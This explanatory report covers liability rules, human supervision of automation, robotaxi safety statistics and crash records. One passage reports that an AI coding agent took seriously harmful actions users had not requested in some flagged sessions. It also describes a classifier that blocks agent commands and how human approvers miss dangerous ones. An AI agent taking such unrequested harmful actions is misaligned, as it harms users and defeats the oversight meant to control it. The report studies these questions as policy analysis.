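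### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU has made that claim easier to bring. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The maker is liable for a defect even if it was not careless, and remains liable for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

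The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in two ways. If the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect if:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage
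- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use

Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. This could matter for neural networks, whose makers may struggle to explain a particular decision. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

If the new directive applied to the taxi that hit the cyclist at dusk in the earlier example, and the cyclist could show that the taxi breached the European standard for people who cross in plain view, the court would presume that the taxi was defective. The maker would then have to prove otherwise. A precise performance standard therefore helps the victim as well as the approval authority. A duty to avoid "unreasonable risk" would help the victim much less, because the cyclist would first have to prove that the risk was unreasonable.

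### Why liability needs logs

All these claims depend on records. To claim from a British insurer, the cyclist must show that the taxi was driving itself, and a simple decision log can establish that. To decide a claim for breach of a driver's duty of care, a court needs to know what the taxi did, so speed data and video become important. A claim that the design was defective may also require the maker's test results and a record of which software version was running.

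Liability alone would not guarantee that these records exist. A court can only order a company to hand over evidence it has, so a careless company that expects to be sued may prefer to record as little as possible, though a careful one has some reason to keep records for its own defence. A legal duty to keep a log removes that choice, so liability works better alongside indirect regulation than in place of it.

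### Bankrupt firms and small losses

A victim with good evidence can still recover little from a company with no money. The European directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims of insolvent firms through public schemes. Such a scheme would pay the cyclist's hospital bills, but it would give the next start-up more reason to be careful only if firms paid into it according to their risk.

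Liability also fails when a large loss consists of many small ones. Suppose a stalled robotaxi delays 300 people by ten minutes each. If their time is worth $24 an hour, each loses $4 and nobody sues. A fleet that did this ten times a day would cost the city about $4.4 million a year, and its operator might never pay any of it. The European directive would not help, since it covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not delay.

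And if a car speeds through a school zone without hitting anyone, there is no loss to claim for. California regulates both cases. It requires companies to report immobilised vehicles, and since July 2026 its police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond. Small losses may be an even greater problem with AI agents, which could overpay by a few cents on each of a million purchases.

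## Do human supervisors catch the machine's errors?

The case for human supervision depends heavily on supervisors noticing the machine's errors. People are bad at this when errors are rare and come without warning, as they do in any system good enough to use. People do better when they have few decisions to make, have information of their own, or work with a machine that signals when it needs help.

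### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS) killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

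| Seconds before impact | The ADS | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision and holds off braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
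| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The automated driving system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

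Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They therefore made the ADS wait one second before any emergency braking, so that it could check the danger or the operator could take over. The ADS did not alert the operator when that second began. If the braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the ADS would only slow the car gradually. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

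That left Vasquez as the main safeguard. Her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Even an attentive operator would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of the car coming out of a curve to stop before reaching Herzberg. Unlike an ordinary driver, who brakes on seeing a pedestrian, a supervisor must also decide that the software isn't going to brake, and waiting to find out uses up some of that time.

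The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

### Why people stop watching

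About 19 minutes before the crash, when the show was already streaming, the automated driving system warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She responded to that alert but did not notice the later error, which came without one.

The NTSB attributes the operator's distraction to automation complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Research in settings such as air traffic control has found the same tendency. People also detect failures less well when failures are rare, so improving the software can make its supervisor worse at catching the errors that remain.

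In one experiment that the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people use a simple flight simulator. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine, and they had to step in if it missed a fault. They noticed about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. But people whose only task was to monitor the engine caught nearly all the failures, at least in half-hour sessions.

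Automation bias is a related problem. People may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. Telling them to pay attention doesn't remove either tendency.

Human supervisors also need time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control at motorway speed, with no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and were typically slower if they had been reading. That may be quick enough when a level 3 car warns its driver well before the end of a motorway, but it is much too slow when there is a pedestrian in the road.

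Experienced professionals can also struggle when automation hands control back to them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. After an instrument failure, the automation returned control to the pilots, who did not carry out the stall recovery procedure. Elish points to research showing that pilots lose skills and situational awareness as automation takes over more of the flying. Google's engineers decided they could not reasonably solve this handoff problem in cars, and changed the focus of their self-driving programme.

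### Approving an AI agent's commands

AI coding agents can provide a more direct test of human approval, because they often ask permission before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if that share of the commands were harmless.

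For an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

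An automatic classifier, a separate program that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5 per cent, which is lower than their rate for all the commands. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the total caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. This weakens the argument that people notice what machines miss.

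The experiment has limits. Anthropic used it to justify making the classifier the default in its product, and the testers were working in an unfamiliar environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. People protecting their own files might be more careful. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions with the classifier. Users weren't assigned to the two groups at random, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

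Users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. They may reject a plan as a matter of taste rather than because it contains an error, but they are clearly reading the plans. Plans also come up less often than commands and describe something the user cares about. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

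### Government algorithms

Governments use software to help officials make decisions such as whom to release on bail or which families to investigate. Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight of such software in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

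Green found two flaws in policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight the policies call for, and the policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can defend buying a poor tool by saying that an official approves its recommendations, while the vendor can say that the tool only advises.

He also cites evidence that people can catch the machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect overrode many of their software's erroneous risk scores. They could compare the score with the callers' reports and other records, which is probably why they did better than someone who sees only the machine's recommendation. Asking people to make their own judgement before seeing the software's advice can also help, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't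 remove it.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved. As with indirect regulation, the whole arrangement is judged in advance, but there is more room to decide that a government shouldn't use the algorithm.

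The requirement for evidence seems right, and meeting it need not be expensive. An agency could do what Anthropic did and plant known errors among the cases its officials review. Even if officials missed many of them, people might still deserve a hearing, because an applicant who contests a decision brings new information.

### Twenty seconds per decision

Human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, Green says in Hindi's *Green* (2025), a University of Michigan news item. If a reviewer needs 20 seconds per decision and works an eight-hour shift with an hour of breaks, they can review 1,260 decisions. If the system makes 100,000 decisions a day, ten such reviewers would leave 87,400 unreviewed. Checking them all would take 80 reviewers.

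If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the system makes 100 errors a day. Ten reviewers checking a random sample will see about 13 of them. They will catch about two of those if they are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, and 11 if they catch 90 per cent. Each reviewer will see an error only about once every five and a half hours of work, and people stop looking when errors are that rare.

The organisation could instead use software to select the riskiest decisions for review. If the 12,600 it selected contained 80 of the 100 errors, the reviewers would catch 11 at the lower rate and 72 at the higher one. They would also come across an error about every 50 minutes, which might help them stay alert. But nobody would review the 20 errors in decisions the software rated as routine. These numbers are invented, but they show that which decisions people review can matter as much as how carefully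 they review them.

### Who takes the blame

Elish argues that when a system fails, a supervisor who had little real control over it can take the blame as the nearest human operator, which protects the system and the people who designed it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters.

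Tempe's police chief suggested within days of the crash that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. Prosecutors later charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

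Vasquez's case fits Elish's argument only partly. She had a clear view of the road, could brake at any time and was breaking a rule against using a phone, so she had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. It is reasonable to hold her responsible for that. But Uber chose to rely on one person for a task that people do badly, and punishing her did not make the task easier for the next operator.

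Elish also describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that detailed records can protect supervisors as well as the public. The Tempe operator's phone records counted against her, but the car's data showed the flaws Uber had asked her to compensate for.

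### Making supervision better

Supporters of human supervision can reply that Tempe shows what happens when a company supervises badly. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 people breaking the phone rule.

After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. The NTSB thought the second operator and the camera began to address the problem, but it did not measure whether operators caught more errors. An operator could still miss a mistake while watching the road, and the camera would not detect that.

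The reply is strongest on workload. In the 1993 experiment, people caught nearly all the failures when monitoring was their only task, whereas Uber had removed the second operator and given the job of recording unusual events to the remaining one, Vasquez. Training alone seems less promising, since Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of it, including exercises with jaywalking pedestrians. More authority would not have helped her either, but it would help an official who needs a manager's permission to reject a score.

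Putting two attentive people in every car is reasonable when testing an unproven system, but in a commercial taxi fleet it would cost more than employing one driver per car.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Driverless taxis still rely on people, but mostly for advice. When a Waymo car meets a situation it can't interpret, it can request help from a remote assistance agent, who views live video from its cameras and may suggest a lane or a path. The car can reject the suggestion, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that its staff do not drive the cars remotely. Reuters also reported that some staff could prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 mph, but had done so only in training.

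Tesla told Markey that its remote staff occasionally drive a car themselves, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort to move it out of a compromising position (letter quoted in TechYes, 2026).

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles on 17 February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though not all are on the road at once. The fleet was driving more than four million miles a week. If its cars average 20 mph, about 1,200 are moving at a typical moment, or 17 per agent. An agent watching those 17 in turn would see each for about three and a half seconds a minute. China long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026).

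Waymo's ratio is workable because its agents help only when a car requests it, so nobody has to watch the car in between. People respond to requests much more reliably than they notice silent failures. But this arrangement can't replace supervision, because a car whose software misclassifies a situation with high confidence won't request help. Uber's ADS did not recognise the danger in Tempe until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a request to be useful. The arrangement also depends on requests arriving at a steady rate, so a power cut that made hundreds of cars request help at once could overwhelm the agents.

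Outsiders know little about how often autonomous cars request help from remote human agents. Senator Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies, including Aurora, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and one question was how often humans intervene. In March 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) reported wide variations in safety practices and "a stunning lack of transparency". Some of the agents work overseas, which Markey considers a safety, security and privacy risk, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

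Regulators could require companies to report requests for help per mile, but the figure would be hard to interpret by itself. A falling rate might mean that the software can handle more situations, or that it has become worse at detecting the ones it can't handle. To tell which, a regulator would also need to know how often the cars crashed or nearly crashed without a request for help.

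## Can statistics show that a system is safe?

If people can't reliably catch a machine's errors as they happen, regulators need evidence that it rarely makes serious ones. The most direct evidence is a count of crashes over many miles. Such counts now show that Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on city streets. The counts don't yet show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because deaths are so rare that even a fleet with none would have to drive a very large number of miles to show that it was safer than human drivers.

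### How long a perfect record has to be

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. If its true rate is *r* deaths per mile and every mile carries the same small risk, the chance of such a record is

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below *r*, the fleet needs a record that a system with that rate would achieve by luck no more than one time in twenty. So $e^{-rn}$ must be at most 0.05, which gives

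$$n \geq \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

Under the rule of three, if a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can be about 95% confident that its death rate is below 3/n per mile. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation for the RAND Corporation in *Driving to Safety* and estimated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

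Even very safe fleets could fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74 per cent chance. A single death, whoever caused it, would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

The human death rate also changes while the fleet is driving. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At a rate of 1.4, a fleet would need to drive only 214 million miles.

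Since any large fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed when some failures occur. The figures in brackets are human rates per 100 million miles.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human one, after a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
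| What its rate is, to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is lower, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is based on about 96 observed events, the number researchers need to measure a rate to within 20 per cent. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, and a safer fleet would have to drive even further.

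Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended pilot studies, other testing methods, and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. Their conclusion still holds for small test fleets, and even a large commercial fleet would take too long to demonstrate a small improvement in safety. At Waymo's early-2026 pace of about four million miles a week, driving the 11 billion miles needed would take 53 years.

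A large improvement is much easier to detect. If a fleet's death rate were 80 per cent below the human rate, it would have about an 87 per cent chance of driving 580 million miles with no more than two deaths, which would be enough to show that its rate is lower. Waymo could reach that distance around the end of 2027 if it kept adding miles at its early 2026 rate. Useful evidence about deaths may arrive fairly soon, but years after the public started riding in the cars.

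### One death in ten million hours

The European Commission suggests a criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a fleet would need 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets this. The imaginary fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would take just over eight years to reach that total. Waymo's entire driverless record up to June 2026 comes to about 13.6 million hours if its cars averaged 20 mph, which is less than half of what is required.

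At 20 mph, the criterion is equivalent to 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the American rate. At 60 mph, it is 0.17. A limit per hour is therefore stricter per mile for a motorway coach than for a city taxi, although a motorway mile isn't necessarily more dangerous.

The Commission derived the figure from accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, and lets makers use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. It intended the figure to apply when a system enters the market, and no maker is likely to have 30 million hours of driving by then. Makers can use the figure as a target when they design and simulate a system, but road records can't confirm that they have met it until much later.

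### Waymo's crash record

The main independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. Eric Teoh and his colleagues counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 64. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

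Waymo publishes a comparison of its crash rates with human benchmarks, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities up to June 2026. Its researchers have also published the method in peer-reviewed journals. One of these papers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles.

| Type of crash | Source | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
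|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable to police | IIHS | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 60–76% lower |
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 79–85% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | 77–85% lower |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | 85–99% lower |

The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes behind each rate, which is 64 in the first row and about 183, 80 and 3 in the others. They treat the human rate as exact, which leaves out little chance variation because human drivers cover billions of miles. They don't account for errors in how researchers chose or adjusted that rate.

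These differences are too large to be due to chance. Waymo also reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, with seven compared with about 93 expected at the human rate. IIHS found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over a shorter period. Both studies rely on mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily and on crash reports that it writes, but the law requires it to file those reports, and NHTSA can investigate if they look wrong.

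Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, so it combines them with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over 271.3 million miles of human driving. Even if nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo car, the company would only now have driven about far enough for that to be meaningful evidence of safety.

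Other companies' safety is even harder to judge. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and ten involving Zoox vehicles, but neither company had published its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. A regulator could fix this at little expense by requiring companies to report their mileage too.

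*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate, so it can include every company without knowing its mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. But a fleet that had each type of crash ten times as often would have the same mix, so this method can't show that driverless cars are safer.

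### Average drivers and careful drivers

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the same places, careful or not. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of replacing ordinary driving with robotaxis, but the benchmark for an automated driving system (ADS) in the UN and British rules is a careful and competent driver.

Waymo uses a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver to test how its software avoids collisions. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. However, Waymo's injury crash rate is far enough below the average driver's to meet a stricter standard. If careful drivers had half the average rate, Waymo's would still be about 64 per cent lower than theirs.

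Newer cars are another demanding benchmark, since many can brake automatically. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. The choice of benchmark made little difference, as injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92 per cent less frequent than for all drivers and 90 per cent less frequent than for drivers of the latest cars.

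### Crashes that nobody reports

Human drivers don't report every crash, whereas companies have to report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property, and 32 per cent of those that injure someone, are not reported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74 per cent lower than the human rate instead of 82 per cent lower. The correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city, but Waymo's rate is lower with or without it.

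For minor crashes, researchers have to make more judgements. IIHS reviewed 736 crashes on public roads in which the ADS was engaged, and judged only 22 per cent serious enough for a person to report. It relied solely on the companies' accounts, which can leave things out. Jang used a language model to classify similar accounts and checked the results against separate data on which parts of the vehicles had touched. Those data showed 26 crashes in which the driverless vehicle had hit the other one, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the companies' descriptions.

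People can also easily compare the wrong units. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo points out that in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the crash rate would make a fleet of average safety look 74 per cent worse than human drivers.

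### Easier roads and empty seats

A robotaxi company chooses where its cars drive. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads the company has already mapped. Waymo partly deals with this by leaving freeway driving out of its human benchmark and by giving more weight to crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most. The weighting can raise the benchmark as well as lower it, because busy central streets tend to have more crashes.

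In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The adjustment may help explain the difference. The studies also cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but anyone quoting a single figure for the city should say which study it comes from.

Waymo can't adjust the comparison with human drivers for the time of day because it lacks hourly figures for human driving. None of its five cities has much snow. If a company suspends its service during a storm, its figures leave out driving in that storm, while the human average still includes it. The published comparison also leaves out freeways, so it can't show whether Waymo's cars are safe on them. California has now barred the cars from freeways.

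Robotaxi crashes injure fewer people partly because some of the cars are empty, on their way to collect a passenger. Among the more severe driverless crashes that Jang examined, 28 per cent injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of similar crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the difference in injury rates.

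Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied. The fall in airbag crashes is almost the same as the fall in injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain most of the improvement. Having fewer people at risk still benefits a city. But a passenger deciding whether to take a robotaxi would want the rate for occupied cars, which requires a separate count of occupied miles.

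### Old miles and new software

Waymo's 271.3 million miles include every version of its software that has driven without a person on board. Waymo explains that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that researchers have long combined different makers' products when they study safety technology. Combining versions is a fair way to judge whether the service has made roads safer so far. But the old miles are good evidence about the safety of last week's update only if the update hasn't made the driving worse.

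Miles driven after a software update can reveal a large mistake fairly quickly. At four million miles a week and its average injury-crash rate, Waymo would have about 12 injury crashes a month. If an update to the whole fleet doubled the rate, there would be about 23, which would usually stand out from normal variation. If the update raised the rate by 20 per cent, Waymo would need roughly 250 million miles, or more than a year of driving, to have a good chance of detecting the increase. It would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

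Waymo has had only about three serious crashes in its whole record, too few to check an update with crash statistics. A maker that wants to rely on miles driven by earlier versions therefore needs a separate argument about what the update changed, with tests of the situations it could affect. Waymo says it evaluates each new version against its own acceptance criteria before release, and describes the crash statistics as a later check on that process.

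### Near misses, hard braking and simulated crashes

Because serious crashes are rare, safety researchers also count events that happen more often, such as near misses and hard braking. These counts predict injuries only through a second number:

$$\text{injuries per mile} = \text{near misses per mile} \times \text{injuries per near miss}$$

Suppose human drivers have 1,000 near misses per million miles and one injury for every 250 near misses, which makes four injuries. A new automated system has only 400 near misses over the same distance, but one injury for every 80, which makes five. Judged by near misses, the system looks 60 per cent safer, but it causes 25 per cent more injuries.

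Near misses can predict differences in harm between systems only if the ratio of injuries to near misses is about the same for each. That ratio may well differ between people and machines. A machine that starts braking in a tenth of a second can safely leave a gap that would be dangerous for a person, so a near-miss threshold based on human reactions would make the machine look worse than it is. The ratio is more likely to be stable between two versions of the same software, but an update that changes how the machine brakes could alter it.

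The count must also include the errors that lead to crashes, but a car that doesn't notice a pedestrian won't brake hard and may not record a near miss. Uber's car in Tempe made no emergency stop before it killed Elaine Herzberg, so someone checking only for hard braking would have found nothing wrong with that drive.

Simulation can produce crashes as well as near misses, without hurting anyone. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated runs with the planning software from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The software crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. At that rate, about 23,000 simulated miles would produce 96 crashes, enough to measure the rate to within 20 per cent. But the software received every other vehicle's exact position from the simulator, so the test couldn't reveal errors in what a car's sensors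 detect. The measured crash rate also depends on whether the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

To study deaths directly, Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes that had occurred between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with Waymo's software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence that the software would prevent many human mistakes. However, the sample contained only crashes that people had got into, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

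The best check on any of these measures is whether it has predicted real crashes. If software versions with more near misses or simulated crashes later had more injuries on the road, a regulator would have good reason to trust the measure for the next version. Waymo's fleet is now large enough to test this for injuries, at least where versions differed a lot, but nobody can test it for deaths yet.

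### Safe on average and dangerous in the rain

A driverless fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall but more dangerous in one situation. In an invented example, people and a driverless fleet each drive 100 million miles in the same dry city.

| Conditions | Miles | Human injury crashes | Fleet injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry or light rain | 99 million | 396 | 79 |
| Heavy rain | 1 million | 10 | 40 |
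| Total | 100 million | 406 | 119 |

The fleet has 71 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall but four times as many in heavy rain. If its owner launched the same cars with the same software in a city where a tenth of all miles were in heavy rain, the fleet would lose its advantage, with about 4.7 injury crashes per million miles compared with 4.6 for human drivers.

Averages from real crash data hide differences too. Waymo reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), as summarised by Jang, compared crashes under matched conditions and found that automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most conditions but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk. The study included cars with driver assistance as well as driverless ones, so its results may not hold for robotaxis,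 but regulators should test how automated vehicles perform at dawn and dusk.

Crash statistics leave out failures that don't involve a collision. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may cause a patient's death without hitting anyone. In a letter to the companies, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described cars that had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and flashing lights. He called this a "functional insufficiency" and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", Axios reports.

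Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, argues that a robotaxi's better safety record on an average road in normal conditions doesn't show how it will behave in disorderly ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes assessing how vehicles behave before companies deploy them on a large scale. NHTSA's planned tests of specific driving skills would serve a similar purpose. Repeated failures around school buses and construction zones show why people want such tests.

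Under the rule of three, if a car passes 300 varied trials of an emergency scene without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail fewer than one in 100 scenes of that kind. A company could run those trials in weeks, whereas waiting for 300 real emergencies would put people at risk. But the result applies only to scenes like the ones in the test. If every trial has a fire engine with its lights on, the car could pass them all and still drive over a fire hose laid across a dark street.

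## Do logs and audits show what happened?

Crash counts, safety cases and claims for damages all depend on records, and most of them come from the company that made the machine. These records can mislead a regulator if something is missing or false, or if nobody independent reads them. Regulators have met all these problems, first with diesel engines and later with driverless cars.

### Cruise's account of a crash

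On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived.

According to Fortune (2024), the car wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, after which pulling over would be sensible. But its cameras recorded the dragging, and by the next morning Cruise's staff had a 45-second video from nine of them.

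Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had then told officials. Cruise filed the firm's report with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators on 3 October. The staff at those briefings planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself", so they didn't mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that their car had caused the first collision.

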